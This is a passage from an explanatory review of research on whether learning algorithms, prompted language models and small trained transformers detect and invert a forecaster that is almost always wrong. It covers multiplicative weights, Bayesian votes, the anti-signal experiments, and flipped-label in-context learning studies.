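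To use D, the list needs a correction such as "move halfway toward the opposite of D's forecast". Suppose this has a weight of 0.8, "move halfway toward A's forecast" has a weight of 0.2, and both A and D say "sun". The forecast that stays unchanged is a 20% chance of sun, which is also the weighted average of A's forecast and the opposite of D's. So this learner, like one with a doubled list, inverts D because somebody included the reversal among its options. Its advantage over the doubled list is that it can make small corrections for milder faults such as overconfidence, which a complete reversal would make worse. However, finding the unchanged forecast can take a great deal of computation when the learner has to predict many quantities at once.

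### Why not just use the Bayesian vote?

The Bayesian vote inverts D without any additions and can also combine several sources, but these advantages depend on assuming that the forecasters' accuracies are fixed and their errors are independent. Littlestone and Warmuth assume nothing about how the outcomes are generated, so their guarantees hold for any sequence. The outcomes may even depend on the learner's earlier forecasts, but not on its random choice in the current round.

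This matters when forecasters copy each other. In the earlier example, five forecasters who all repeated one weather model, which was as accurate as A, outvoted the opposite of D in a log-odds vote. Over 1,000 days, that vote makes about 350 mistakes, while inverting D would make about 50. Multiplicative weights, run on the six forecasters and their opposites, has an upper limit of about 85 mistakes, even without any information about the copying.

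A learner that behaves like a Bayesian doesn't automatically have this protection. Anand and colleagues trained a transformer and found that it lacked the protection when an adversary chose the outcomes.

Littlestone and Warmuth also offer a version for experts whose quality changes. It stops shrinking a weight once that weight is a small enough fraction of the total, so an expert with a terrible record can regain influence quickly. If the rounds fall into several stretches, each with its own best expert, the learner's mistakes are at most a constant times the sum of those experts' mistakes, plus a term proportional to ln N for each stretch. Suppose D is wrong for 50 days and then becomes honest. A Bayesian learner starting from Beta(1,1) would need 50 correct forecasts to bring D's weight back to zero. If its list included the experts' opposites, this version of Littlestone and Warmuth's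 learner could switch from the opposite of D to D after a handful of mistakes.

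## Do prompted language models invert an expert that is almost always wrong?

A language model can learn from a record of experts' forecasts and outcomes without being given an algorithm. It might follow the expert with the best record, as multiplicative weights soon does, or notice that the worst expert's forecasts are useful when reversed. Anand and colleagues tested two models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B, on forecasters much like A, B, C and D. At its best, DeepSeek-V3 did about as well as a learner that ignores the misleading forecaster. On average, neither model came near the accuracy it would have reached by inverting this forecaster's predictions.

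### Earlier tests of regret

*Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) had already used regret to study how language models make decisions. Models chose repeatedly from a fixed set of actions. In the basic version, a model saw after each choice the loss that every action would have brought, just as the learner in the weather town sees how every forecaster did. A model passed if its regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, so that its average regret per round shrank toward zero.

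The models passed on a large share of the loss sequences, including some that changed arbitrarily over time, and in repeated games against each other. But Park and colleagues found simple cases in which even GPT-4, then one of the most advanced models, failed. To explain the successes, they showed that a model trained on human decisions could, under certain assumptions, behave like follow-the-perturbed-leader, an algorithm that adds random noise to each action's record and then picks the action that looks best.

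Follow-the-perturbed-leader only picks from the list it has, so in the weather town it would settle on A and never do the opposite of D. Both it and a learner that inverts D would pass Park and colleagues' test. To tell them apart, a researcher needs a task that includes a source like D and must check how far regret falls below zero.

### The anti-signal task

Anand and colleagues built such a task and called it the anti-signal regime. They compared it with two regimes that have no misleading expert:

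| Regime | Best expert's accuracy | Other experts' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stratified | 90–100% | 65–80%, 55–70% and 45–60% |
| Flat | 60–70% | 40–60% for all three |
| Anti-signal | 60–70% | 40–60% for two, 0–10% for one |

Each regime had 30 sequences of 100 rounds. The experts' accuracies were drawn at random from their ranges, and their letters were shuffled. The outcome of each round was a coin toss, each expert's accuracy stayed the same throughout, and the experts' errors were independent. A vote with log-odds weights works best under these conditions, so nothing about the task itself made inversion risky.

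The models played each sequence in two wordings, an abstract one in which experts predicted 0 or 1 and a weather one in which forecasters predicted "sunny" or "rainy". They played each wording with and without a note. In both cases, the model saw the growing record of forecasts, its own predictions and the outcomes. With a note, it also wrote up to 500 words after each outcome, which it could read before its next prediction. The note added no new information about the experts, but the model could use it to track how often each one was right.

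### DeepSeek-V3's results

In the anti-signal regime, adding a note lowered DeepSeek-V3's average regret from 17.5 to 5.0 in the abstract wording and from 21.9 to 12.5 in the weather wording. In the stratified regime, it lowered average regret from 13.9 to 7.6 (abstract) and from 12.7 to 7.7 (weather).

The best expert in the flat and anti-signal regimes makes about 35 mistakes in 100 rounds. Adding 35 to the regret therefore gives the model's approximate number of mistakes, which the table compares with those of three simple algorithms:

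| Learner | Mistakes, flat | Mistakes, anti-signal |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority vote | 45 | 62 |
| Multiplicative weights | 38 | 40 |
| Bayesian vote | 38 | 6–7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, abstract, no note | 43 | 53 |
| DeepSeek-V3, abstract, note | 41 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-V3, weather, no note | 44 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-V3, weather, note | 44 | 48 |

The two regimes differ only in that the anti-signal regime replaces one of the three experts near chance with one who is almost always wrong. This greatly helps a learner that inverts bad advice, and the Bayesian vote's mistakes fall from 38 to six or seven. A learner that discounts bad experts has no use for either expert, so it should do about equally well in both regimes, as multiplicative weights does. A learner that keeps trusting everyone should do much worse in the anti-signal regime, as the majority vote does.

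Without a note, DeepSeek-V3 was in the last group. It made 10 to 13 more mistakes in the anti-signal regime than in the flat one, and with the weather wording it did clearly worse than a coin flip. The misleading expert was evidently still moving the model's predictions toward the wrong answer. A majority vote among the other three experts would have made only about 43 mistakes.

With a note, the model made about as many mistakes in both regimes when the wording was abstract, as it would if it were discounting the misleading expert. With the weather wording, it still made a few more mistakes when that expert was on the panel, so it did not even fully discount the expert's advice.

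Comparison with the stratified regime shows how much information the model left unused in the anti-signal regime. The best expert in the stratified regime is about as informative as the misleading expert in the anti-signal regime, and the Bayesian vote is right in 93.5% of rounds in both. With a note and the abstract wording, DeepSeek-V3 made about 13 mistakes in the stratified regime and 40 in the anti-signal regime. Part of this gap arises because the other experts are also better in the stratified regime, where even a simple majority vote is right 81% of the time.

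### What the notes recorded

Anand and colleagues did not tell the model what to write in its note. In the weather wording, it usually settled on a running count of how often each expert had been right. In their printed examples from the anti-signal regime, where B is the misleading expert and C is the best, the note read "A:5/11, B:1/11, C:7/11, D:4/11" after 11 rounds and "A:19/51, B:3/51, C:31/51, D:24/51" after 51.

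These counts are all that a learner needs for a Bayesian vote. With the Beta(1,1) prior, they give the following log-odds weights:

| Rounds | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | −0.15 | −1.70 | +0.47 | −0.47 |
| 51 | −0.50 | −2.51 | +0.42 | −0.11 |

After only 11 rounds, B's weight is larger than the other three combined. From then on, a learner with this note could do very well by looking only at B's forecast and predicting the opposite.

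Yet none of the notes stated such a rule. According to Anand and colleagues, the model used its counts mainly for "following the best expert while ignoring the adversarial one". The closest any note came to a reversed rule was the entry "A wrong when predicts 1", in the stratified regime. This implies "predict 0 when A predicts 1", but the model didn't write that.

The notes were also less reliable than these examples suggest. Across the 30 anti-signal sequences, the final note identified the misleading expert as the worst in 60% of the cases that Anand and colleagues could parse. After 100 rounds, that expert has been right about five times and every other expert at least about 30 times, so an accurate count would almost always put it last. The other 40% of notes therefore can't have contained an accurate count. Some recorded only the latest round. In the weather wording, six of the 30 final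 notes did this, and 23 were running counts.

A model that correctly notes which expert is worst hasn't necessarily recognized that the expert does worse than chance, although a count like 3 out of 51 is evidence that the expert does.

Keeping count was not enough for good predictions, either. With the weather wording, the notes were mostly running counts, but regret averaged 12.5. With the abstract wording, only 10 of the 30 final notes were running counts and 17 were lists of individual rounds, yet regret averaged only 5.0. Those lists grew so long that the prompt passed 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), compared with about 20,000 with the weather wording. The model may have drawn on the full record as much as on its notes.

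Software outside the model could turn the counts into a vote. *Counting Moves, Weighing Voices* (2026) describes this arrangement for a panel of language models that give their own answers. A Bayesian rule combines the answers and treats a consistently wrong member's answer as evidence against that answer, so a panel with such a member can be more accurate than one in which every member is honest. The language models don't have to perform the inversion, though, because the formula does it.

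### When the note is the only memory

Anand and colleagues also ran a version in which the model could not see earlier rounds and had only its latest note. They did this partly to include Qwen-3-14B, a much smaller model, which can read at most 40,960 tokens at once. With both the full record and the notes in its prompt, it ran out of space after 42 to 50 rounds. The comparison runs without a note still had the full record. The average regrets in the anti-signal regime were as follows:

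| Model and wording | Full record, no note | Note only |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, abstract | 17.5 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3, weather | 21.9 | 13.3 |
| Qwen-3-14B, abstract | 16.5 | 20.3 |
| Qwen-3-14B, weather | 19.5 | 19.3 |

DeepSeek-V3 did better with a short note it had written than with the complete record. In the abstract wording, it also tallied the experts' results more often when it didn't have the record, and 23 of the 30 final notes were running counts. In the weather wording, seven notes split each expert's count by the actual weather, such as "sunny 22/39, rainy 18/61". Anand and colleagues regard this as a failure because it makes the experts harder to rank. Separate counts would be useful if some experts were biased toward one answer, but none were in this task.

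Qwen-3-14B never kept a running count in these runs. Its notes described only the latest round, for example "Expert A was correct, Experts B, C, and D were incorrect", and each note replaced the one before. Such a note doesn't distinguish an expert who is wrong 95% of the time from one who guesses at random and was wrong in the latest round. Qwen-3-14B therefore failed to detect the misleading expert and couldn't reliably discount or invert its advice. Across the three regimes and two wordings, relying on the note raised regret in five of the six comparisons and barely changed it in the sixth. The worst case was the weather wording of the stratified regime, where regret rose from 13.1 to 32.0 although one expert was right at least 90% of the time.

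Size might explain why DeepSeek-V3 kept count and Qwen-3-14B didn't, since DeepSeek-V3 has about 45 times as many parameters. But the models also differ in training, and Anand and colleagues did not try to separate the two.

### Did DeepSeek-V3 invert without saying so?

DeepSeek-V3 did best in the anti-signal regime when it had both the full record and a note in the abstract wording, with a regret of 5.0. With the note alone, its regret was 11.3. Anand and colleagues call the result "consistent with an implicit inversion strategy". They suggest that the model may have detected from the full record that one expert was almost always wrong, and used this without mentioning it in its notes.

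It is also consistent with discounting. These are the regrets that different strategies would have on average in this regime:

| Strategy | Regret |
|---|---|
| Majority vote of all four experts | 27 |
| Toss a coin | 15 |
| Multiplicative weights | 5 |
| Follow the best expert from the start | 0 |
| Bayesian vote | −28 |
| Invert the misleading expert from the start | −30 |

Multiplicative weights achieves a regret of 5.0 without inverting any expert. If the model had inverted consistently, its regret would have been far below zero, even if it had spent the first 10 or 20 rounds learning which expert to invert.

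Occasional inversion could still explain the improvement from 11.3 to 5.0, a drop from about 46 mistakes to 40. The model would have improved by this much if it had either inverted the misleading expert on 15% of rounds or followed the best expert on 56%, and otherwise played as before. The averages can't distinguish these two explanations.

The averages also don't rule out inversion in a few individual runs. Regret varied widely across the 30 runs, with a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 10.2, but few runs can have been very far from the mean. If three had matched the Bayesian vote's regret of −28, each would have been 33 below the mean, and the standard deviation would have been at least 11 even if the other 27 runs had been identical. At most two runs can therefore have matched the Bayesian vote. By the same reasoning, at most nine can have had a regret of −10 or lower, which a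 learner would rarely reach without using the misleading expert.

Individual predictions would settle whether the models invert the misleading expert. A learner that inverts it and a learner that follows the best expert make different predictions only when the two experts agree. With accuracies of 65% and 5%, the experts agree on about 36 rounds in 100, and both are wrong on 33 of them. On these rounds, the learner that follows the best expert makes nearly all its mistakes, while the inverting learner is right 91% of the time. Anand and colleagues saved every prediction, so they could count how often DeepSeek-V3 went against both experts, but they report only the total regret and the contents of the notes.

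### The prompt and the ban on reasoning

The instructions may have steered the models toward discounting the misleading expert. Anand and colleagues told the models that some experts might be "consistently more accurate than others" and asked them to "figure out which experts are most trustworthy", but did not mention that an expert might be consistently wrong. A model that takes this literally will rank the experts by trustworthiness and follow the top one, even though the misleading expert's forecasts carry the most information.

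However, the instructions did not rule out inversion. The models were also instructed to be as accurate as possible over time, and inverting is by far the best way to do that. A person who kept the count in the example above and saw "B: 3/51" might well think of doing the opposite of what B says, despite the instructions about trust. Anand and colleagues did not vary the wording of this request, so the effect of the wording is unknown.

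Anand and colleagues also switched off the models' thinking modes, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and prohibited tools, code and explanations. When four new forecasts arrived, the model had to look up each expert's record, reverse the misleading expert's forecast and weigh it against the others without writing anything down. Following the expert with the highest count takes fewer steps than this.

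But the ban explains only part of the result, because the model could write anything in its notes. It recorded that B was right 3 times out of 51, when "Predict the opposite of B" would have been shorter and made the next prediction easy. To write that, the model would have had to draw the conclusion from the counts without first working it out in writing. Written reasoning is not strictly necessary for the task, since a small transformer that Anand and colleagues trained on sequences of experts inverted an expert that was almost always wrong without it.

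### Newer models and models that reason

DeepSeek-V3 came out in December 2024 and Qwen-3-14B in April 2025, and both are well behind the reasoning models of 2026. Tests of newer models have covered parts of the anti-signal task, but none has combined a source that is right less often than chance with outcomes that would let the model learn this.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested whether reasoning helps a model act on what it has learned from examples. Each prompt contained past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features and a known outcome, and one new case. The model estimated the probability of the outcome in the new case and separately chose an action, given the penalty for each kind of error. Sun and colleagues could then check whether a bad choice came from a bad estimate or from failing to act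 on a good one. Their measure of regret compares the model with an ideal decision-maker, so unlike regret against the best expert, it can't be negative.

With no features or just one, GPT-5.5 had zero regret when it reasoned at medium effort. Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also had zero regret at high effort. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5 often chose actions that didn't fit its own estimates, even in these simple cases. Sun and colleagues then gave it the correct probabilities and asked only for the action. It reliably chose well with reasoning, but its choices fitted the probabilities only 87–90% of the time without it.

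This supports the idea that the ban on reasoning held DeepSeek-V3 back, since turning "3 out of 51" into a prediction is also a step from an estimate to an action. But it doesn't show that a reasoning model would invert an expert that is almost always wrong. In Sun and colleagues' data, each active feature always made the outcome more likely, so no feature was ever evidence against it. And with three or five features, which is about as complicated as a panel of four experts, even models that had been perfect in the simple cases made errors, mostly in their estimates.

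Reasoning doesn't guarantee inversion in small models. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave four-option multiple-choice questions to two small models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, with thinking switched on. Instead of having the models learn how accurate an independent predictor was, they stated its accuracy in the prompt. They also told the models which option the predictor had picked and that, when wrong, it picked one of the three wrong options at random.

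If a predictor is right 0% of the time, its choice rules out that option. Both models nevertheless moved toward it:

| Predictor's stated accuracy | Qwen picks the named option | Gemma picks the named option |
|---|---|---|
| No predictor | 49% | 49% |
| 0% | 79% | 73% |
| 25% (chance) | 85% | 72% |
| 95% | 94% | 75% |

The stated accuracy was often false. The "0%" predictor named the correct option for 44% of Qwen's questions and 40.5% of Gemma's, so a model that knew the answer had reason to doubt the description. That doubt would justify ignoring the predictor, but it wouldn't explain why a model moved toward the predictor's answer. A source described as "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" also drew both models slightly toward its answer, though much less than the user's dog did.

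The same models could respond to an explicit negation. When the prompt said that a professor thought a given option was not the answer, both models became less likely to choose it. They had difficulty inferring from an expert's low accuracy that the answer was probably something other than the expert's answer. DeepSeek-V3's notes show the same gap, since they contain the low count but not the conclusion.

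Larger models are more sensitive to how reliable a source is. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) gave two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude 5 models (Sonnet and Opus) questions that the models could answer correctly on their own. They added a claim that a wrong answer was correct, from a source described as right 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. The models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose. However, the questions had up to ten options, and with ten options a source that is right 20% of the time is still better than chance, so the models were right to give it less weight and had no reason to invert it.

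## Can a transformer be trained to invert a misleading expert?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, can learn to invert a misleading expert when trained only to predict outcomes. Besides testing DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-3-14B, Anand and colleagues trained a transformer with 126,000 parameters, about one five-millionth the size of DeepSeek-V3. When one of the four experts was right less than 10% of the time, the trained transformer predicted 81.6% of outcomes correctly. A learner that ignored the misleading expert would have predicted about 65% correctly.

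### The model and its training

The model has two layers and processes one round at a time. It receives the four experts' predictions, makes its own, and then receives the outcome and which experts were right. It has access to earlier rounds only through a memory of 64 numbers, to which it adds an update after each round. For comparison, Anand and colleagues trained a version with a discrete memory, which holds a single token from a vocabulary of 311.

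In the training sequences, a coin toss decided each outcome, and the experts' accuracies were random values between 30% and 90%. The sequences grew in stages from 5 rounds to 200. The training loss depended only on the probability the model gave to the true outcome, not directly on what it stored in its memory or which experts it trusted.

The test used the same three regimes as the experiments with prompted models. These are the shares of correct predictions over 100 rounds:

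| Learner | Stratified | Flat | Anti-signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, continuous memory | 93.4% | 62.1% | 81.6% |
| Transformer, discrete memory | 81.2% | 55.3% | 39.7% |
| Multiplicative weights | 93.6% | 61.8% | 60.2% |
| Bayesian vote | 93.5% | 62.3% | 93.5% |
| Majority vote | 81.1% | 55.3% | 38.0% |

The model with continuous memory did about as well as the Bayesian vote in the first two regimes. In the anti-signal regime it fell short of the Bayesian vote but clearly beat multiplicative weights, which only discounts unreliable experts, even though the misleading expert was far less accurate than any expert in the model's training data. The discrete version did little better than a majority vote in any regime, so it didn't even learn to discount.

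### Why predicting outcomes teaches inversion

The training loss was log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true outcome. The average loss is lowest when the model's probability equals the true probability given everything it has seen. Suppose the only expert is right 30% of the time. The average loss per round is 1.37 bits if the model trusts the expert with 70% confidence, 1 bit if it ignores the expert and always says 50%, and 0.88 bits if it inverts the expert's predictions with 70% confidence. A model that has learned to discount this expert can therefore reduce its loss further by inverting the expert's predictions.

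This incentive exists only if the training data include experts who do worse than chance. A third of the range from 30% to 90% lies below 50%, so about 80% of the training sequences had at least one such expert. If all the accuracies had been between 50% and 90%, inverting an expert would only have raised the loss.

Anand and colleagues also trained the same network on data in which the outcomes usually followed one hidden expert. Discounting works well on such data, and multiplicative weights is the best method. In one of two training runs, the network's probabilities differed from those of multiplicative weights by 0.0015 on average. The other run learned the method only partly, with an average difference of 0.065. The successful run shows that the same network can learn either to discount a misleading expert or to invert its advice, depending on the training data.

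In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) give more general evidence that training data determine what a transformer expects. They trained small transformers on sequences from random sources and compared them with Bayesian predictors designed for the same kinds of source. The simplest sources were biased coins, whose tosses resemble an expert's record if heads means "right". One transformer was trained on coins that landed heads either 20% or 80% of the time, and another on coins with any bias. On new coins of the first kind, the first transformer's total loss over 256 tosses was 2.293 bits lower than the second's, close to the 2.290-bit difference between the corresponding Bayesian predictors.

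### The gap to the Bayesian vote

In the anti-signal regime, the trained model still made about 12 more mistakes per 100 rounds than the Bayesian vote. This may be partly because the model's training included no experts with accuracy below 30%, while the Bayesian vote allowed for every accuracy.

A learner that took this range literally would treat D as if it were right 30% of the time and give it a weight of −0.85 instead of −2.94. Two mediocre forecasters could then outweigh D's negative weight. Suppose A is right 65% of the time (a weight of +0.62), B 60% (+0.41) and C 50%. Whenever A and B both agree with D, the learner would follow them, although all three are probably wrong. It would be right on about 84% of days, compared with 95% if it gave D the correct weight.

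More experience might not correct such an assumption. In another of Feder and Urbanke's tests, each of 64 symbols stood for a pair of numbers, and each number followed its own random process. They shuffled the symbols so that the pairs the transformer had learned no longer fitted the data. A Bayesian predictor that kept assuming the old pairs would keep losing about 2.24 bits per symbol, however long the sequence. The transformer was still losing 2.31 bits per symbol after 1,024 symbols. Anand and colleagues did not train their model on a wider range of accuracies, so it is unclear how much of the gap such training would close.

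### What the memory contains

Anand and colleagues used linear probes to test what the model stores in its memory. These probes estimate a quantity from a weighted sum of the memory's 64 numbers. One probe recovered each expert's number of errors, relative to the average of the four, almost perfectly. It still worked on rounds 201 to 400, beyond the longest training sequence, and old errors counted as much as recent ones. A probe for the log-odds weights was less accurate and failed after round 95. The model therefore seems to store error counts and convert them into votes when it makes a prediction.

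The counts alone don't show whether the model discounts or inverts, because multiplicative weights and the Bayesian vote both use them. The model's predictions are more informative. The Bayesian vote and a simple majority vote disagreed on 32% of rounds. On those rounds, its predictions matched the Bayesian vote 85% of the time in one training run and 96% in the other.

Two interventions confirmed that the model uses what it stores. In the first, Anand and colleagues ran two sequences with different best experts for 50 rounds, then continued the second sequence with the memory from the first. When the two best experts disagreed, the model followed the first sequence's best expert 92–93% of the time, compared with 6–7% when the second sequence kept its own memory. After 20 more rounds, it still did so 74–80% of the time.

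The second intervention shifted the memory in the direction that the probe associates with one expert's errors. This lowered the share of rounds on which the model followed that expert from 61% to 27%. With shifts of the same size in a random direction, it was 42–43%.

Neither intervention tested inversion directly. The first measured whether the model followed the best expert. The second covered only rounds where the chosen expert disagreed with most others, so a model that had merely stopped relying on this expert would have followed it less often, as would one that inverted its predictions. A more direct test would add errors to the expert's record until its accuracy was far below chance, then check whether the model predicted the opposite of what the expert did, even when most other experts agreed with that expert.

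### A hand-built network that only discounts

Anand and colleagues also set every parameter of a two-layer transformer by hand so that it runs the weighted majority algorithm. The network stores the logarithm of each expert's weight in its memory. To predict, it uses attention, which sets how much each part of the input contributes to the result. The softmax function turns the stored logarithms into shares of attention, and the network outputs the total share of the experts who predict 1. After the outcome, it adds a fixed amount to the stored value of every expert who was right. In a simulation of 500 rounds, its decisions matched the algorithm's every time.

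Softmax shares are always positive, so this network can only reduce D's influence toward zero. This limit comes from the algorithm the network runs, since other transformers can subtract an expert's vote in later calculations. Both the algorithm and the hand-built network could invert D if their inputs also included the opposite of each expert's prediction.

### Does the memory have to be continuous?

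The discrete version's memory holds only about 8 bits, compared with 2,048 for the continuous one, so it might have failed for lack of space. Anand and colleagues tested this by varying the amount of memory. The table shows regret over 1,000 rounds with experts from the training range:

| Learner | Memory | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 to 16 discrete tokens | 8–132 bits | 141 to 148 |
| Majority vote | none | 144 |
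| Hand-designed multiplicative weights | 8 bits | 14.6 |
| Hand-designed multiplicative weights | 12 bits | 4.8 |
| Transformer, continuous memory | 2,048 bits | −21.1 |
| The same, with compressed memory | 80 bits | −20.5 |
| LSTM | 2,048 bits | −23.9 |
| GRU | 2,048 bits | −26.7 |
| Bayesian vote | unlimited | −27.9 |

An eight-bit memory is enough for a much better learner than the discrete transformer became, and giving the transformer 16 times as many tokens did not help. It had difficulty learning to use the memory. A likely reason is that training makes many small adjustments, while a discrete memory can only jump from one token to another. DeepSeek-V3's notes were made of words, which are also discrete, but it could keep useful counts in them because it already knew how to count.

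The LSTM and the GRU are older types of network that also carry a set of numbers from one step to the next. Both had lower regret than the transformer, so learning to weigh experts in this way doesn't require a transformer. How the network updates its memory can matter, though. When the transformer replaced its continuous memory each round instead of adding to it, its regret was 15.9 in one training run and 137.5 in the other.

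### Does training on predictions also guarantee low regret?

A model trained on typical sequences may predict those well and still do badly when an opponent chooses the outcomes. *Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) studies when such training also guarantees low regret. In its setting, a model predicts the next outcome, and a learner picks an action at random, strongly favoring those that look best given the prediction. Regret is how much worse the learner does than the best fixed action, such as forecasting rain every day.

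Some training data produce a low-regret learner, such as data from a Pólya urn, a random process in which an outcome becomes more likely each time it occurs. After seven rainy days and three sunny ones, the chance of rain is 8/12, which is also the estimate of a learner that starts from a Beta(1,1) prior. A learner that acts on these predictions closely imitates multiplicative weights. But a model that has learned that sun is always twice as likely as rain will keep favoring sun even if it rains every day, and its regret will grow steadily.

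Mohri and colleagues prove that any such model can be made safe if it has access to the whole history. The safe version follows the original model until the original's regret becomes unusually high, then switches to the urn's predictions. It almost never switches on the sequences that the original model was trained for. If a model has access to only a limited stretch of history, making it safe may require a longer stretch.

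They also trained a three-layer transformer on data designed to teach this switch. Its regret per round shrank toward zero in all eight test environments, and it did as well as the original on the original data. Anand and colleagues' model had no such safeguard, so it lost the protection of multiplicative weights when an adversary chose the outcomes.

Low regret doesn't require inversion, however, so training a model to minimize regret could teach it only to discount D. In *Training with (Swap) Regret Loss in a Single-Layer Self-Attention Model*, Park and Ozdaglar (2026) analyze a small attention network whose training loss is the square of its regret. They prove that the gradient of this loss is zero at a parameter setting where the network runs smoothed fictitious play. This method chooses each action with a probability that falls exponentially with the action's past losses, as in multiplicative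 weights. If the actions were "follow A", "follow B" and so on, the network would discount D.

The squared loss also penalizes a learner as heavily for making 30 fewer mistakes than the best forecaster as for making 30 more. Park and Ozdaglar's proof doesn't establish that training would reach this stationary point, and it assumes that losses are random and no action is better than another on average. The proof still illustrates an advantage of training on outcomes, where the loss keeps falling as long as the model gets more information out of D.

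### From a small model to a large one

Because the small model succeeded, a general limitation of transformers can't explain DeepSeek-V3's failure to invert. DeepSeek-V3's training or the way the task was presented is a more likely cause. The small model was trained only on this task, with up to 2.6 million sequences. After every round, its input stated which experts had been right, whereas DeepSeek-V3 had to infer this by comparing the forecasts with the outcome. The small model also doesn't read ordinary language, so its success is no reason to expect that it could recognize a misleading document or colleague.

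Large language models also learn by predicting what comes next, so their training could in principle reward inverting a misleading source. That would require training text that includes both sources that are usually wrong and the outcomes that show their errors, and nobody knows how common such text is. Feder and Urbanke expect transformers to stop matching Bayesian predictors when the training data don't come from a stable family of sources. Their largest model had only 26 million parameters, and they note that matching a Bayesian predictor's loss doesn't prove that a network performs the same calculation.

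Training a large model on sequences like those of Anand and colleagues might teach it to invert numbered experts. It would still have to do the same with sources that look quite different, such as a software tool with swapped labels.

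## Can a language model apply a reversed rule once it has the evidence for it?

DeepSeek-V3 recorded in its notes that one expert was almost always wrong, but it never wrote down the rule "predict the opposite". A model might stop there because it never concludes that the opposite is likely, or because it can't apply a reversed rule even when it has one. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by making the reversal obvious, either in every example or in a plain statement, and checking whether the model applies it.

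### Examples with swapped labels

A common test of in-context learning gives the model a list of film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", and asks it to label a new one. In the flipped-label version, the researcher swaps the labels, so every favourable review is marked "negative" and every unfavourable one "positive". A model that has learned the rule will label the next favourable review "negative". The reversal is easy to detect because every example shows it, but the model has to go against what the labels normally mean, in effect treating its own usual answer as the source that is always wrong.

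Early results suggested that models made little use of the labels in their examples. In 2022, Sewon Min and colleagues found that random labels barely lowered accuracy, and Liu (2026) replicated this result in *In-Context Fixation*. But random labels, unlike swapped ones, contain no rule, so a model that has already learned what "positive" means does best by ignoring them.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels in several two-label tasks and gave each model 16 examples per label. They scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that was normally 90% accurate would score 10% if it reversed every answer. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with swapped ones, which is the score it would get if it reversed about 84% of its answers. The accuracy of GPT-3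 models fell only to about 50%. They had stopped relying on the usual meaning of the labels but had not reversed it, much as a learner might discount a misleading adviser's answers without choosing the opposite ones.

Wei and colleagues also compared Google's PaLM with Flan-PaLM, a version trained to follow instructions. When the examples had swapped labels, PaLM often followed them, and its accuracy measured against the original labels fell as low as 31%. Flan-PaLM's accuracy never fell below chance. Flan-PaLM did better than PaLM when the labels were the meaningless words "foo" and "bar", so it could learn a new rule from examples but had difficulty when the rule contradicted the meaning of the labels.

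Training on meaningless labels helps only partly. In *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), models trained this way followed swapped labels much better than instruction-tuned models did, but averaged over all the tasks, they were still not significantly better than guessing.

### Can small models do it?

*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025) concludes that small models can't follow swapped labels, but its main evidence is a score that would be zero for any model. The study tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on eight tasks, with up to eight examples per prompt, and found a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero for every model and task. This rate counts answers that match both the true label and the swapped label. Since the two always differ, even a model that reversed every label perfectly would score zero.

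A more informative measure is how often the answers match the swapped label, which in a two-label task is 100% minus the accuracy. These are the results for short film reviews with eight examples:

| Model | Accuracy, normal examples | Follows swapped label, swapped examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 91.9% | 62.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 92.5% | 52.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.0% | 47.9% |
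| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 90.7% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 91.8% | 39.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 93.1% | 37.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 84.2% | 33.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 90.7% | 18.4% |

A model that guessed would follow the swapped label half the time, so the instruction-tuned Llama's 52.6% is hardly evidence of reversal. The examples had disrupted its usual answers without replacing them with the opposite ones. The base version followed the swapped label 17% of the time with two examples, 34% with four and 63% with eight, the only one of these results above chance. The share was still rising steeply at eight examples, the most tested, whereas Wei and colleagues had used 32 in their two-label tasks.

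The prompt may also have discouraged reversal. Even when the labels in the examples were swapped, the instruction was still to classify the review's sentiment as positive or negative, so applying the reversed rule meant disobeying it. This could help explain why the instruction-tuned Llama reversed less often than the base version.

A model can have low accuracy for reasons other than reversal. When Llama 3.2 3B judged whether two sentences had the same meaning, it was right 34.8% of the time with swapped labels and only 42.9% of the time with correct ones, so it was evidently bad at the task even without reversal.

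In tasks with more than two labels, Krishna Kumar replaced each label with the next one on a list, so "world affairs" became "sports", "sports" became "business", and so on. With eight such examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 gave news stories their true label 44% of the time, down from 86% with correct examples. But it did not learn the new labels. It gave the shifted label only 21% of the time, less than the 25% expected from guessing among four labels. The other 35% of its answers matched neither.

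### Why another study found that small models succeed

Wang, Tse and Zhu (2025) came to the opposite conclusion in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*. All seven models they tested learned from the swapped labels when given up to 32 examples, on tasks that included detecting hate speech and judging sentiment. The models had about a billion parameters each and included transformers, state-space models (which compress the text so far into a memory of fixed size) and hybrids of the two.

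The disagreement may be mostly about the baseline. Wang and colleagues measured how much a model improved over its score without examples, while Krishna Kumar's results are easiest to judge against chance. Without examples, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 labels 90.4% of the short film reviews correctly, so it matches the swapped label only 9.6% of the time. After eight swapped examples, it matches 52.6% of the time, a gain of 43 points but only about 3 points above chance. Both studies may have seen similar behavior. Wang and colleagues also allowed four times as many examples, which may have helped their models, but a gain over the score without examples does not establish that a model did better than chance.

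### Examples against word meanings

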